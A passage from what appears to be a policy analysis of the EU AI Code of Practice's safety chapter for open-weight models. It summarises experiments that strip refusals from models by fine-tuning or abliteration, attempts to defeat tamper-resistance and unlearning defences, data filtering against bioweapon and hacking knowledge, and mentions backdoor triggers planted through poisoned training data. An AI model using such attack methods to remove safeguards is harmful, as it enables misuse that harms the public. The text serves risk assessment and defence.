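| Techniques for safe ecosystems of AI agents, such as model identification | Survives in part. A website can turn away agents without identification, but a user can strip the identification from a copy. |
| Emerging techniques, such as making the model's reasoning transparent | Varies. An honest operator can still read the reasoning, but a criminal has no reason to look for warning signs. |

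Only some of these safeguards are in the weights. Of those, data filtering seems the most promising for an open release, because an attacker has to add an ability the model never had rather than switch off a refusal. The Code's own example, though, is filtering out data that might give the model bad tendencies, such as misreporting its own reasoning, rather than data on weapons. Recital (f) comes closer to addressing dangerous knowledge. It encourages targeted methods that reduce biosecurity risks without unduly harming useful biomedical abilities, and acknowledges that such precision takes more technical effort.

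Tools that potential victims can use to protect themselves deserve more attention than they usually get. A tool that finds and fixes security flaws protects its users even against attackers whose copy of the model has no safeguards, whereas a filter published alongside the weights only helps users who want to behave well. A provider could legitimately count this protection in its risk estimate if it has evidence that enough potential victims will use the tool in time.

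A licence that forbids misuse is a weaker substitute, because it may influence companies that worry about being sued but will not stop someone already planning a serious crime.

### The argument from removable safeguards

Put together, these provisions support the following argument:

1. A provider may release a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable.
2. Those risks include the risks from versions without safeguards, to the extent that people can obtain them.
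3. Once the weights are public, people can make, use and share such versions, and the provider cannot stop them.
4. A safeguard counts toward acceptance only if it is robust enough against the attacks that the release makes possible.
5. Some of the provider's safeguards are not robust enough against fine-tuning.
6. Therefore, the risks must be acceptable without those safeguards.

The first premise comes directly from Measure 4.2. But providers set their own criteria, so a provider with lax criteria could accept the whole argument and still publish the weights.

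A provider could challenge the second premise by arguing that the glossary covers only versions the provider made itself. The entry leaves some room for this, since it says that "model" refers to the relevant versions "as the context requires". But even if that argument succeeded, the provider would still have to consider what happens when people remove the safeguards, because the safety margin must allow for safeguards failing, whoever defeats them.

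The third premise is mostly a matter of fact, although fine-tuning a very large model takes expensive hardware and some expertise, which will deter most people who want to misuse one. This deterrent is weaker when people share fine-tuned models, because one competent person can do the fine-tuning for everyone else.

The fourth premise is more open to dispute, because "sufficiently robust" does not mean impossible to remove. A safeguard that costs several million euros to defeat might be robust enough if the provider's scenarios involve small criminal groups and nobody with more money is likely to defeat it and share the result. The provider would still have to consider how fast that cost might fall. Measure 5.1 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, and a safeguard that sometimes fails can meet that standard.

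Whether the fifth premise is true depends on the safeguard and the model. Experimenters have repeatedly removed refusal training at low cost, while data filtering has held up better in some tests. In recital (g), Signatories recognise that the precautionary principle matters particularly for systemic risks that they cannot fully assess with the available data. So a provider that does not know whether a safeguard will last should not assume that it will.

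Even if all five premises hold, the conclusion doesn't settle whether the risk is acceptable, because a dangerous capability doesn't always lead to harm. A model without safeguards might explain how to make a toxin, but an attacker would still need the materials, laboratory skill and motive, and might have found the explanation elsewhere. The provider's risk estimate has to account for all of these factors. Many models would pose acceptable risks even without safeguards.

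The chapter does not ban open release either, and several provisions assume that it can happen. Measure 3.5 lists publishing the weights as one way to give outside evaluators access. The duty to protect the weights from theft lasts until the provider publishes or securely deletes them. The staging example in Measure 5.1 suggests not publishing the weights "initially", which implies that a provider may do so later. The argument puts a condition on open releases that gets harder to meet as models become more capable.

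### The same model behind an interface and in the open

The example below shows how the form of release can change the result. Its numbers are invented, and the Code does not prescribe this method.

Suppose a model has reached a risk tier for cyber offence. Under the provider's Framework, a model in this tier is acceptable only if its release would cause no more than 0.05 additional severe attacks a year, or one every twenty years. The provider estimates that people will make 200 serious attempts a year to use the model for such an attack. Without safeguards, one attempt in 1,000 would succeed only because of the model. The provider doubles its final estimate in case its testers missed something or better tools make the model more useful.

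When the provider offers the model only through an interface, it protects it with refusals, filters and account bans. In testing, these stop 95% of misuse attempts, and the provider assumes 90% to be cautious. If it publishes the weights, the filters and bans no longer apply. The provider's testers managed to remove the refusals on a modest budget, so it assumes that 80% of attempts will use a copy without them. To simplify the calculation, it assumes that refusals stop the other 20%.

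| | Behind an interface | Weights published |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 200 | 200 |
| Attempts that get past the safeguards | 20 | 160 |
| Additional attacks a year, at 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| After doubling for the safety margin | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Limit in the Framework | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Result | Acceptable | Not acceptable |

Both columns use the same model and test scores. The open release exceeds the limit more than sixfold because many more attempts get past the safeguards.

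The provider could still look for safeguards that would stop at least 87.5% of attempts after publication, since the doubled figure exceeds 0.05 if more than 25 of the 200 get through. Alternatively, it could make the underlying model less dangerous. If 160 attempts still got through, the chance that each one caused an additional attack would have to fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 6,400. Filtering the training data might achieve this, if attackers could not easily restore what was removed.

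A weaker model could pass with no safeguards. If it turned only one attempt in 10,000 into an additional attack, all 200 attempts could use a stripped copy and the rate would be 0.02 attacks a year, or 0.04 after doubling for the safety margin. But the margin has to last. If better tools made each attempt four times as likely to succeed after three years, the actual rate would rise to 0.08, above the limit. A provider with a closed model could then tighten its filters, while one that had published the weights would have needed a larger margin from the start.

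The example favors open release in one respect, because it assumes the same number of attempts in both cases. Some people might avoid a service that keeps logs but use a model on their own computer. But defenders would also have access to the published weights and might use them to prevent some attacks. A real assessment would have to estimate both effects.

### How the wording changed during drafting

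Earlier drafts mentioned open-weight models more often but gave less detail on how well their safeguards must hold. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) already applied its safety commitments to models with systemic risk whether or not they were open source. Its open-source exemption covered only the transparency rules, as in the final Code.

In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025), the chairs relaxed several requirements that would have been difficult for open-weight developers. According to the change notes, they dropped a duty to monitor models after retirement partly because it seemed hard to carry out for open-weight models. They made it optional to collect information through licensing. They also limited the comparison of risks with and without safeguards to what was "appropriate", because it might not make sense to remove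 some safeguards, such as alignment techniques built into pre-training.

That draft also treated open releases as a separate category, with definitions of "open-weight", "open release" and "closed release". Developers were to use best efforts to release models in stages where necessary, for example with a closed release before an open one. They had to plan how they would stop supplying a model if necessary, unless they had released it openly. One of the chairs' drafting principles was that commitments might need adapting where weights are freely released, because providers then have different tools for managing risk. This is the best support for the lenient reading of Measure 5.1.

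The third draft mainly required safeguards to be proportionate and state-of-the-art. It added that they need not always reduce every systemic risk as far as possible. Its Measures on safeguards did not mention fine-tuning attacks or adversarial pressure, although an appendix already listed removable guardrails as a source of risk.

The final text of July 2025 made several changes that matter for open weights:

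- Measure 5.1 gained the robustness standard, with fine-tuning attacks as an example.
- The glossary gained its entry for "model", which includes versions with few or no safeguards.
- The comparison in the Model Report lost the words "as appropriate" and now uses the fully elicited model. Providers therefore don't have to work out how to undo every safeguard built into training.
- The definitions of open and closed releases disappeared. The Code now refers to models whose parameters are "publicly available for download".

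By contrast, starting with a closed release is now only one of the optional safeguards in Measure 5.1. It used to be an example of a practice that developers should make their best efforts to adopt where necessary.

On the whole, this history favours the strict reading. The drafters added fine-tuning attacks to the sentence where they tell providers to consider their release strategy, and removed the suggestion that open releases might need adapted commitments. The removal is weaker evidence than it looks, because the suggestion came from a list of drafting principles, not from a commitment, and the final chapter leaves out the whole list.

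### Reactions from open-source and safety groups

Open-source organisations objected mainly to other parts of the drafts. *EU AI Act*, Hugging Face's comments on the third draft, criticised the inclusion of loss of control among the main risks. Hugging Face, which runs the largest site for sharing open models, considered the risk, as defined, closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard. It argued that without a scientific consensus, developers could not meaningfully prove they had been diligent. Large companies might produce results that seemed relevant, it said, but smaller and open developers, who depend on collaborative science, could not.

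The drafters kept loss of control as a specified risk. The complaint about small developers has limited force here because few of them can afford to train a model with 10^25 FLOP, and recital (h) allows smaller companies simpler ways to comply. But the point about proof also applies to safeguards, because an open-weight provider has to show that its safeguards will withstand attacks nobody has invented yet, and there is no agreed test for that.

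Some open-source advocates had also worried that the Code would force them to restrict how people use their models, which would conflict with open-source licensing. The third draft partly addressed this in its copyright section, by exempting models under free and open-source licences from having to prohibit copyright-infringing uses. Neither that draft's safety section nor the final safety chapter has such an exemption. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* still lists Mistral AI, a French company known for its open-weight models, among the signatories.

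Safety groups have generally wanted firmer conditions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, welcomed the final chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes assessing, for each tier of capability, whether open release is safe under current conditions and what further safeguards it would need. More advanced models would face stricter conditions, and in future only verified users might get access to some models' weights.

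A signatory could adopt such a scheme under the Code today by writing the conditions for open release into its risk tiers, though Measure 5.1 does not require this. Restricting weights to verified users would bring back part of the original problem, because any of those users could leak them.

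## What experiments show about safeguards in open-weight models

For a safeguard in an open-weight model to count in the risk assessment, the provider has to show that it will still work against people who can retrain the model. Researchers have tested this by attacking models and measuring what changed. How well a safeguard survives depends mostly on whether it limits which requests the model complies with, as refusal training does, or what the model is able to do, as data filtering does.

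Testers measure a model's willingness to help with harmful requests by sending such requests and grading the replies, and they measure its ability by setting exams or practical tasks. The two are easy to confuse, because a model may answer every question about nerve agents but get the chemistry wrong, or may score zero on a weapons exam only because it refused to answer.

### How much fine-tuning it takes to remove refusals

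Researchers have found refusals easy to remove ever since they first tried. In 2024, a group undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than $0.20, and showed that the attack also worked on the open-weight model Llama 2. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) recounts this result and argues that restricting open weights does not address the real weakness, since many companies also sell fine-tuning of their closed models. Closed models do share this weakness, but the companies keep control of the fine-tuned versions.

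Models have changed a lot since then, so a provider needs newer evidence. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent test, ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences. It assumed an attacker who has the weights, can try many settings and wants a competent model that complies with harmful requests. For each pair of model and attack, it tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge exam by no more than a tenth.

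The limit on lost knowledge matters because a crude attack can damage a model so badly that it complies with any request but is of little use to a criminal. When the researchers ignored the limit and only maximised harmfulness, one eight-billion-parameter model's exam score fell from 59% to 18%.

The researchers graded answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for fuller, more specific and more convincing answers. After the worst attack, all 21 models scored above 0.74, and those with seven or eight billion parameters and no added defence scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Even fine-tuning on harmless data made models more compliant with harmful requests, so a company that adapts a model can unintentionally weaken its refusals.

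Most of these models had at most eight billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. But in a smaller experiment on larger models, 64 harmful examples were enough to bring a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the eight-billion-parameter version. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that additional training cut the refusal rate of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters, to nearly 0% on unsafe requests while preserving its abilities. These results show no sign that larger models are better at keeping their refusals.

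These experiments test only whether a model will comply with harmful requests. A small model can get a harmfulness score of 0.9 without being able to help anyone build a weapon, so the experiments can't show that a particular release is too dangerous. They do show that a provider shouldn't rely on refusals to stop anyone who is prepared to fine-tune a model or download a copy that someone else has fine-tuned.

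The provider can still claim a smaller benefit, because some people will use the original model and give up when it refuses. To quantify that benefit, the provider would need evidence about how many would-be attackers give up that easily. To claim more, it would have to attack its own model at least as hard as Hossain and colleagues attacked theirs, and report that the model still refused.

### Training a model to resist tampering

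Several groups have tried to make safeguards harder to remove. In one common approach, the developer simulates the attack during training by fine-tuning a copy of the model to be harmful, seeing how the copy changes, and adjusting the original so that the same attack would achieve less. TAR, a method from 2024, works roughly this way. Another method, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing whenever a dangerous topic comes up.

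The simulated attack is the weak point of these methods, because a real attacker can choose different data, a different training speed or many more training steps (small adjustments of the weights). According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but when other researchers attack the same kind of defence, the best results drop to several hundred steps.

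*TamperBench* tested seven defences on three models and attacked all 21 combinations. None of the defences withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. One defence, TAR, did best on an eight-billion-parameter Llama, where it lowered the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79. It had no effect on the other two models.

A version of TAR released by its developers lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also greatly reduced the model's general performance. Before any attack, the model got about 18% on the general exam, compared with about 45% for the same model without TAR. Some of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. A provider is unlikely to release a model with that much damage, so this version of TAR would probably not reduce risk in practice.

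The defences did better against a weaker attacker. Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 steps, with harmful material making up only 2% of the training data, and tuned the defences against it. One defence, Booster, then cut the harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only to 0.41 on another. When the researchers returned to the full-strength attack, every score rose to at least 0.82.

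A closed provider could use the weak-attack result as evidence, because its customers might hide a few harmful examples in an ordinary dataset and it can limit how long they train. The same result would provide little evidence in a Model Report for an open release, because nobody can limit people who have the weights to 64 training steps.

Some attacks don't require fine-tuning. One of these, abliteration, removes the internal pattern that a model uses when it refuses. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) notes that TAR and a similar method, SEAM, assume an attacker has to fine-tune the model, and that nobody had tested either against abliteration. Adding another defence, ART, to TAR made a small Llama model relatively more robust to both fine-tuning and abliteration. This may be a real improvement, but later attacks have repeatedly overturned similar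 results.

"Unlearning" has a more ambitious aim, which is to delete dangerous knowledge from a finished model. If it worked, the model would be unable to help with dangerous requests rather than just trained to refuse them. But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that existing techniques hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Researchers have undone leading methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten examples unrelated to the dangerous topic. Those examples couldn't have taught the model the missing facts, so the facts must still have been there.

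A model that scores low on an exam after unlearning may still have the ability being tested and have only stopped displaying it. A provider that relies on unlearning should therefore repeat the exam after some light fine-tuning, including on unrelated text. If the score jumps, the provider should treat the model as still having the knowledge.

Researchers are also working on mathematically verifiable safety limits for models. These would come closest to the high-assurance guarantees that the Code lists among its example safeguards, but according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, nobody has demonstrated them at frontier scale.

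### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Safeguards added after training may fail because, on one hypothesis, fine-tuning usually makes only small changes to a model and leaves its existing knowledge in place, so more fine-tuning can undo those changes. If so, it makes sense to intervene earlier and keep harmful knowledge out of the model.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, all with the same design, 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of training text. They trained one on unfiltered data. For the others, they first removed documents related to biological threats.

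The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist of words such as "pathogen". A small AI classifier could then check the flagged documents and restore those it classified as harmless. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, between 8% and 10% of the total. Filtering with the classifier added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

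The researchers used WMDP-Bio to measure dangerous knowledge safely. It is a public set of multiple-choice questions about topics close to bioweapons, such as how viruses become more transmissible. They found that always picking the longest answer gave 46% accuracy, so they dropped questions that other models could guess from the answer options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model could not compare the options.

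On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related scientific text, in up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best defences added after the original training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not bring the knowledge back in the filtered models.

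This evidence concerns ability, and it is much stronger than anything available for refusals, but it assumes a fairly weak attacker. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost roughly $100 to rent. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) makes the same point and notes that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Retraining a frontier model would cost more because it is much larger, but the cost of computing probably isn't the main obstacle for a serious attacker.

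Obtaining the training material may be an obstacle to retraining a model for dangerous uses. The attack used about 24,000 documents that experts had already collected as part of a project that cost more than $200,000. A dataset of truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble and require rarer expertise. That would stop most individuals and small groups, but not a state weapons programme. It would stop nobody if someone else shared a model already retrained on such data. How good the data needs to be is still unknown.

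Attackers can also get around filtering without any training, by supplying the missing information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well because they could still read and reason about biology. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no model in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with the supplied abstracts.

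O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the gap may matter less than it seems, because an attacker who can find the right paper could read it themselves. That is a fair point about a single fact, but it is less reassuring for models stronger than these, which can read hundreds of papers, connect them and explain the result to a beginner.

Filtering training data seems to limit what a model knows but not how it tends to behave. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness or obedience can emerge from almost any text. If they are right, filtering best suits the Code's chemical and biological risks and would do less about loss of control, which depends heavily on a model's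 tendencies.

The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also small and weak. They handled only text, weren't trained as assistants, and stopped training once the unfiltered version reached 50% on the original exam. OpenAI had less encouraging results with a more capable model, gpt-oss. It filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and roughly halved the amount of some other biology-related data. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similarly capable OpenAI model trained on the full amount of that data, and found no clear difference in biology. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because halving the data on a topic is much milder than removing it, but it shows that a provider can't assume its filter worked.

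In a Model Report, a provider could cite *Deep Ignorance* as a reason to expect filtering to help. To rely on filtering under Measure 5.1, it would need to repeat the attacks on its own model. It could then claim, for example, that the model still lacks certain virology knowledge after 10,000 steps of training on the best public data, but not that the model is unable to help someone who already has the right documents.

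### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking skills

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried filtering on a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about three trillion parameters. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data because it planned to publish the weights. To measure the difference, it also trained a version without this filtering.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the test. The model gets the source code of a real program with a recently disclosed flaw, such as the Linux kernel, along with the compiled program and a short hint. It has to exploit the flaw well enough to run code of its choice, with the program's usual protections switched on, and has three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results:

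| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The new model gained 47.7 percentage points over its predecessor with filtering and would have gained 57.2 without it, so filtering prevented only about a sixth of the increase.

There are two likely reasons why the effect was so much weaker than in *Deep Ignorance*. The first is that Moonshot AI made its cuts in the later stages of training. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage that follows the main training run. The cuts therefore probably left in place whatever Kimi K3 had already learned about security.

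The other reason is that hacking draws on general programming skill. According to Maier, Moonshot did not set out to teach the model to hack. The ability grew as the company scaled up post-training, and Moonshot traced it to security material mixed into its general data and training tasks. The company removed that material but kept the ordinary coding tasks. A model that can repair complex software already has much of the skill needed to break into it, and a provider can't filter out that skill without giving up the coding ability it wants to sell.

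The test measures ability and assumes a user with a good technical setup who does not modify the model. It does not cover an attacker who trains the model further on writing exploits, which might recover some or all of the missing 9.5 points. It also does not cover the effect of refusals. An attacker would have had little to remove from Kimi K3, since its safeguards did not block offensive hacking work when British and American government institutes tested it, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

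Outside testing confirms that the released model is still good at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran it on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into over many steps. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the model was the first open-weight model to match Anthropic's closed model of June 2026 on three new ranges. Neither model completed the hardest range.

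Moonshot deserves credit for publishing a comparison with and without the safeguard, which resembles what the Code requires in a Model Report. But its filtering cut the share of tasks solved by only about a tenth. In the previous section's invented example, the provider of the cyber model had to cut the danger of each attempt by about 84% before it could publish the weights. The share of tasks solved is only a rough guide to danger, but a reduction as small as Moonshot's seems unlikely to make an unacceptable risk acceptable.

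Moonshot justified the release mainly by arguing that stronger closed models had already been public for at least three months and that open access helps defenders. Whether the Code allows such comparisons is a separate question from whether the safeguard works.

### Worst-case testing by the developer

A provider can also disregard its safeguards and test how dangerous the model would be in the hands of a skilled attacker. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, by fine-tuning the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking and then testing the result.

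Wallace and colleagues assumed a much stronger attacker than the other experiments did. This attacker has technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. It lacks only the ability to build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, the researchers used the training system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

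The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing requests. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions, including laboratory protocols in which it had to find errors that another model had inserted. For hacking, they trained it on 264 security competition challenges, in which the solver has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

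On a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored about 0% because it refused to answer. Human experts scored about 20%, and the fine-tuned model scored higher than they did. A provider that had tested only the released model would have concluded that it was harmless on this measure.

The fine-tuned model did less well on other biology tests, and it still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in protocols. It scored one point higher than o3, OpenAI's leading closed model at the time, on one of the company's internal tests and lower on the rest. In separate tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3.

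Fine-tuning barely changed the hacking results. The fine-tuned model did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error, and it failed every task on the simulated networks unless it got hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly or giving up too early on a promising approach, which a little more security training didn't fix.

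Under its safety framework, OpenAI rates a model's biological capability "High" if the model could give novices meaningful help creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its internal safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach a High level in biology, chemistry or hacking. OpenAI then published the weights.

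Tests of fine-tuned models fit the Code better than the other evidence here. They measure both whether a model complies with harmful requests and whether it is capable of carrying them out. If the fine-tuned model stays far enough below the relevant risk tier, the provider doesn't have to show that any safeguard will last.

The method still gives only a lower bound on what attackers could achieve. Wallace and colleagues list several ways they may have fallen short. Their training sets were fairly small, and their hacking data contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model basic tools, although other researchers have got better results from systems that split work among several copies of a model. They also didn't try putting back the biology documents OpenAI had filtered out, an obvious step for a well-funded attacker.

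A provider could allow for some of this in its safety margin, but it is hard to say how much to allow. For instance, Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking challenges. That many attempts might alert the owner of a live system, but an attacker searching public code for flaws could make them unnoticed. Whether the model falls within a tier could therefore depend on which attack the provider considers.

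The conclusion about gpt-oss also doesn't carry over to newer models. It was reassuring because the underlying model was not capable enough to be very dangerous, but open-weight models have since become much better at hacking, as Kimi K3.1 Pro shows. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach the "High" level.

According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model known to have had a published test of this kind before release. Cost is a weak reason for a provider covered by the Code to skip such a test, since a budget of about a million dollars is small compared with the cost of training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP.

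## When a comparison with other models lightens the duties

Under Appendix 2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a provider may need less outside testing and less reporting if it shows that its model is no more dangerous than an existing one (a "similarly safe or safer model"). Under Commitment 6, a provider need not protect a model's weights from theft if anyone can already download a more capable model.

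Developers often argue that a release is acceptable because equally capable models are already available. The Code does not contain this marginal-risk argument, although providers can use parts of the argument when they estimate risk.

### Similarly safe or safer models

Appendix 2 compares a new model with a "safe reference model", one systemic risk at a time. A model can therefore qualify for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. An existing model can serve as the reference if it meets three conditions:

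1. It was on the market before the Code came out on 10 July 2025. Otherwise, it must have gone through the full assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office must have received its Model Report.
2. The signatory has "sufficient visibility" into its characteristics, such as its architecture, capabilities, propensities, safeguards and affordances (what its setup makes possible, such as using tools).
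3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model has to meet three more:

1. The signatory foresees no materially different way for the risk to come about.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks. The signatory may disregard negligible differences and small gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
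3. The signatory knows of no difference between the models that would foreseeably make the risk materially higher, and has no other reason to think it is higher.

The signatory must also leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and for anything it does not know about the reference.

Models from before July 2025 can serve as references even if nobody has assessed them under the Code. This allowance is limited in practice because those models are now far behind the frontier, so a new model that scores no higher than one of them is weak by current standards.

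If the new model qualifies, the provider can skip several duties:

- It does not need independent evaluators to test the model for that risk before release (Appendix 3.5).
- After release, it does not have to give outside evaluators free access to the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards (Measure 3.5).
- It does not have to update the Model Report every six months, provided the model qualifies for every identified risk (Measure 7.6).
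- It does not have to publish a summary of the Model Report (Measure 10.2).

For an open-weight model, the exemption from outside testing before release matters most, because that testing is the main independent check before the provider publishes the weights, which it cannot take back.

The provider must still identify the risks, decide whether they are acceptable, and send the AI Office a Model Report that justifies the comparison. METR's template also lets the provider run "lighter-touch evaluations" on such a model. The Code supports this less clearly, since Appendix 2 refers to "reduced" parts of the assessment but no Measure expressly exempts a provider from running its own full evaluations.

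A reference model can also lose its status, for instance if a serious incident shows that its risks were not acceptable. A provider that relied on it then has six months to find another reference model or complete everything it skipped. For an open-weight model, outside evaluators might find a serious problem only after the weights have spread, so a provider planning an open release would do well to have the outside tests done anyway.

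### When a closed model becomes downloadable

Suppose a company serves a model through an API, completes the full assessment and reports to the AI Office. Six months later, it wants to publish the same weights and use the API version as the reference model. The API version meets the conditions for a reference model, and the benchmark scores match because the weights are identical.

A version with published weights would usually fail the comparison, because losing the API's safeguards creates materially different risk scenarios and foreseeably increases the risk. In the hypothetical cyber example, publishing the weights raised the estimated number of attacks eightfold, although the model's test scores stayed the same.

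The company cannot avoid the problem by saying that both are the same model, because the glossary defines "model" in comparisons as a single version. Also, under Measure 7.6, a provider that deliberately makes a material change to a model's affordances must complete a new full assessment before putting the change on the market. Under Measure 1.2, it can reuse earlier results that are still appropriate. Some capability scores might qualify, but tests of API-based safeguards would not.

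The comparison could succeed for a model that would pose little danger even without safeguards, since losing them would not materially increase the risk. The company would have to show this by testing a version that does not refuse requests.

### A rival's model as the reference

Suppose a company wants to publish a model about as capable as a rival's open-weight model. It has downloaded the rival's weights, but the rival has not disclosed its training data.

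If the rival released its model after 10 July 2025, the first condition requires the AI Office to have received a Model Report on it. A rival that has not signed the Code may never have written one, so the company may fail this condition. Even if the rival has signed, the company may struggle to check whether the Office has received a report, because providers need not show their reports to competitors.

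The missing training data makes the second condition harder to meet. Appendix 2.1 presumes sufficient visibility if the signatory has all the information it would need for a full assessment, "including the model parameters". Under the glossary, whatever follows "including" is a minimum, so the weights are necessary for this presumption but not enough. In its template, METR interprets the requirement as access to "weights and training details". According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of sixteen notable open releases included the training data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. Signatories therefore probably cannot rely on the presumption for most rival models.

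The company could still try to prove that it knows enough about the reference model, because the Code allows for some gaps. Appendix 2.1 does not list training data among the characteristics the company must understand, and Appendix 2.2 tells signatories to allow for "a lack of information about the reference model" in their safety margin.

How much seems reasonable depends on the risk. For biological weapons, the company can fine-tune the rival's model and measure what it can do. Loss of control depends more on tendencies that may appear only in rare situations. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can let an attacker trigger unwanted behaviour with specific prompts. A company that cannot inspect the data could easily miss such a trigger.

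The rival's model must also have no obvious safety problems. Kimi K3 would be a doubtful reference for cyber offence, for example, because its safeguards did not block offensive hacking work in government tests.

### The security exemption

Commitment 6 requires signatories to protect their models against theft, leaks and unauthorised access. A model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download, probably because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free.

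The exemption in Commitment 6 covers only security duties. Unlike Appendix 2, it does not require the downloadable model to be safe, so an unsafe open release could end those duties for every less capable model.

The Code does not define "inferior". A model that scores lower than an open-weight rival on average might still be better at designing pathogens, which would make its weights worth stealing. Signatories must interpret the Code in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk, so the exemption should apply only if the open-weight model is better in every area relevant to those risks. The comparison is again between single versions, so a company may have to keep guarding a version specially trained for hacking even if its ordinary version is exempt.

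Article 55(1) of the AI Act also requires adequate cybersecurity, but it has no exemption like the one in Commitment 6. A provider that relies on that exemption therefore risks the AI Office deciding that very light protection is inadequate, even for a model nobody needs to steal.

Publishing the weights also ends the security duties under the Code, though the sensible reading is that it ends them only for the published version. A more capable version that stays on the company's servers still needs protection. The version the company plans to publish also needs protection until it is uploaded, because a leak would release the model before the company had decided whether its risks were acceptable.

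### How far behind open-weight models are

The security exemption and the marginal-risk argument both depend on how capable the best downloadable models are. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that scores models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight release, he looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score.

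| Open-weight model | Days behind closed models when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337, compared with 368 for the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A closed model had first reached 337 points 93 days earlier. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

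Other estimates are similar. The research group Epoch AI found that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026 on its own index. Mozilla estimated the gap at about 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks each kind of model can complete.

The result of such a comparison can depend on which tests are used, however. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed closed ones by roughly four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. This may be because developers of open-weight models tune them more closely to public tests. If so, a provider that used only public benchmarks might wrongly conclude that its closed model was less capable than an open-weight one.

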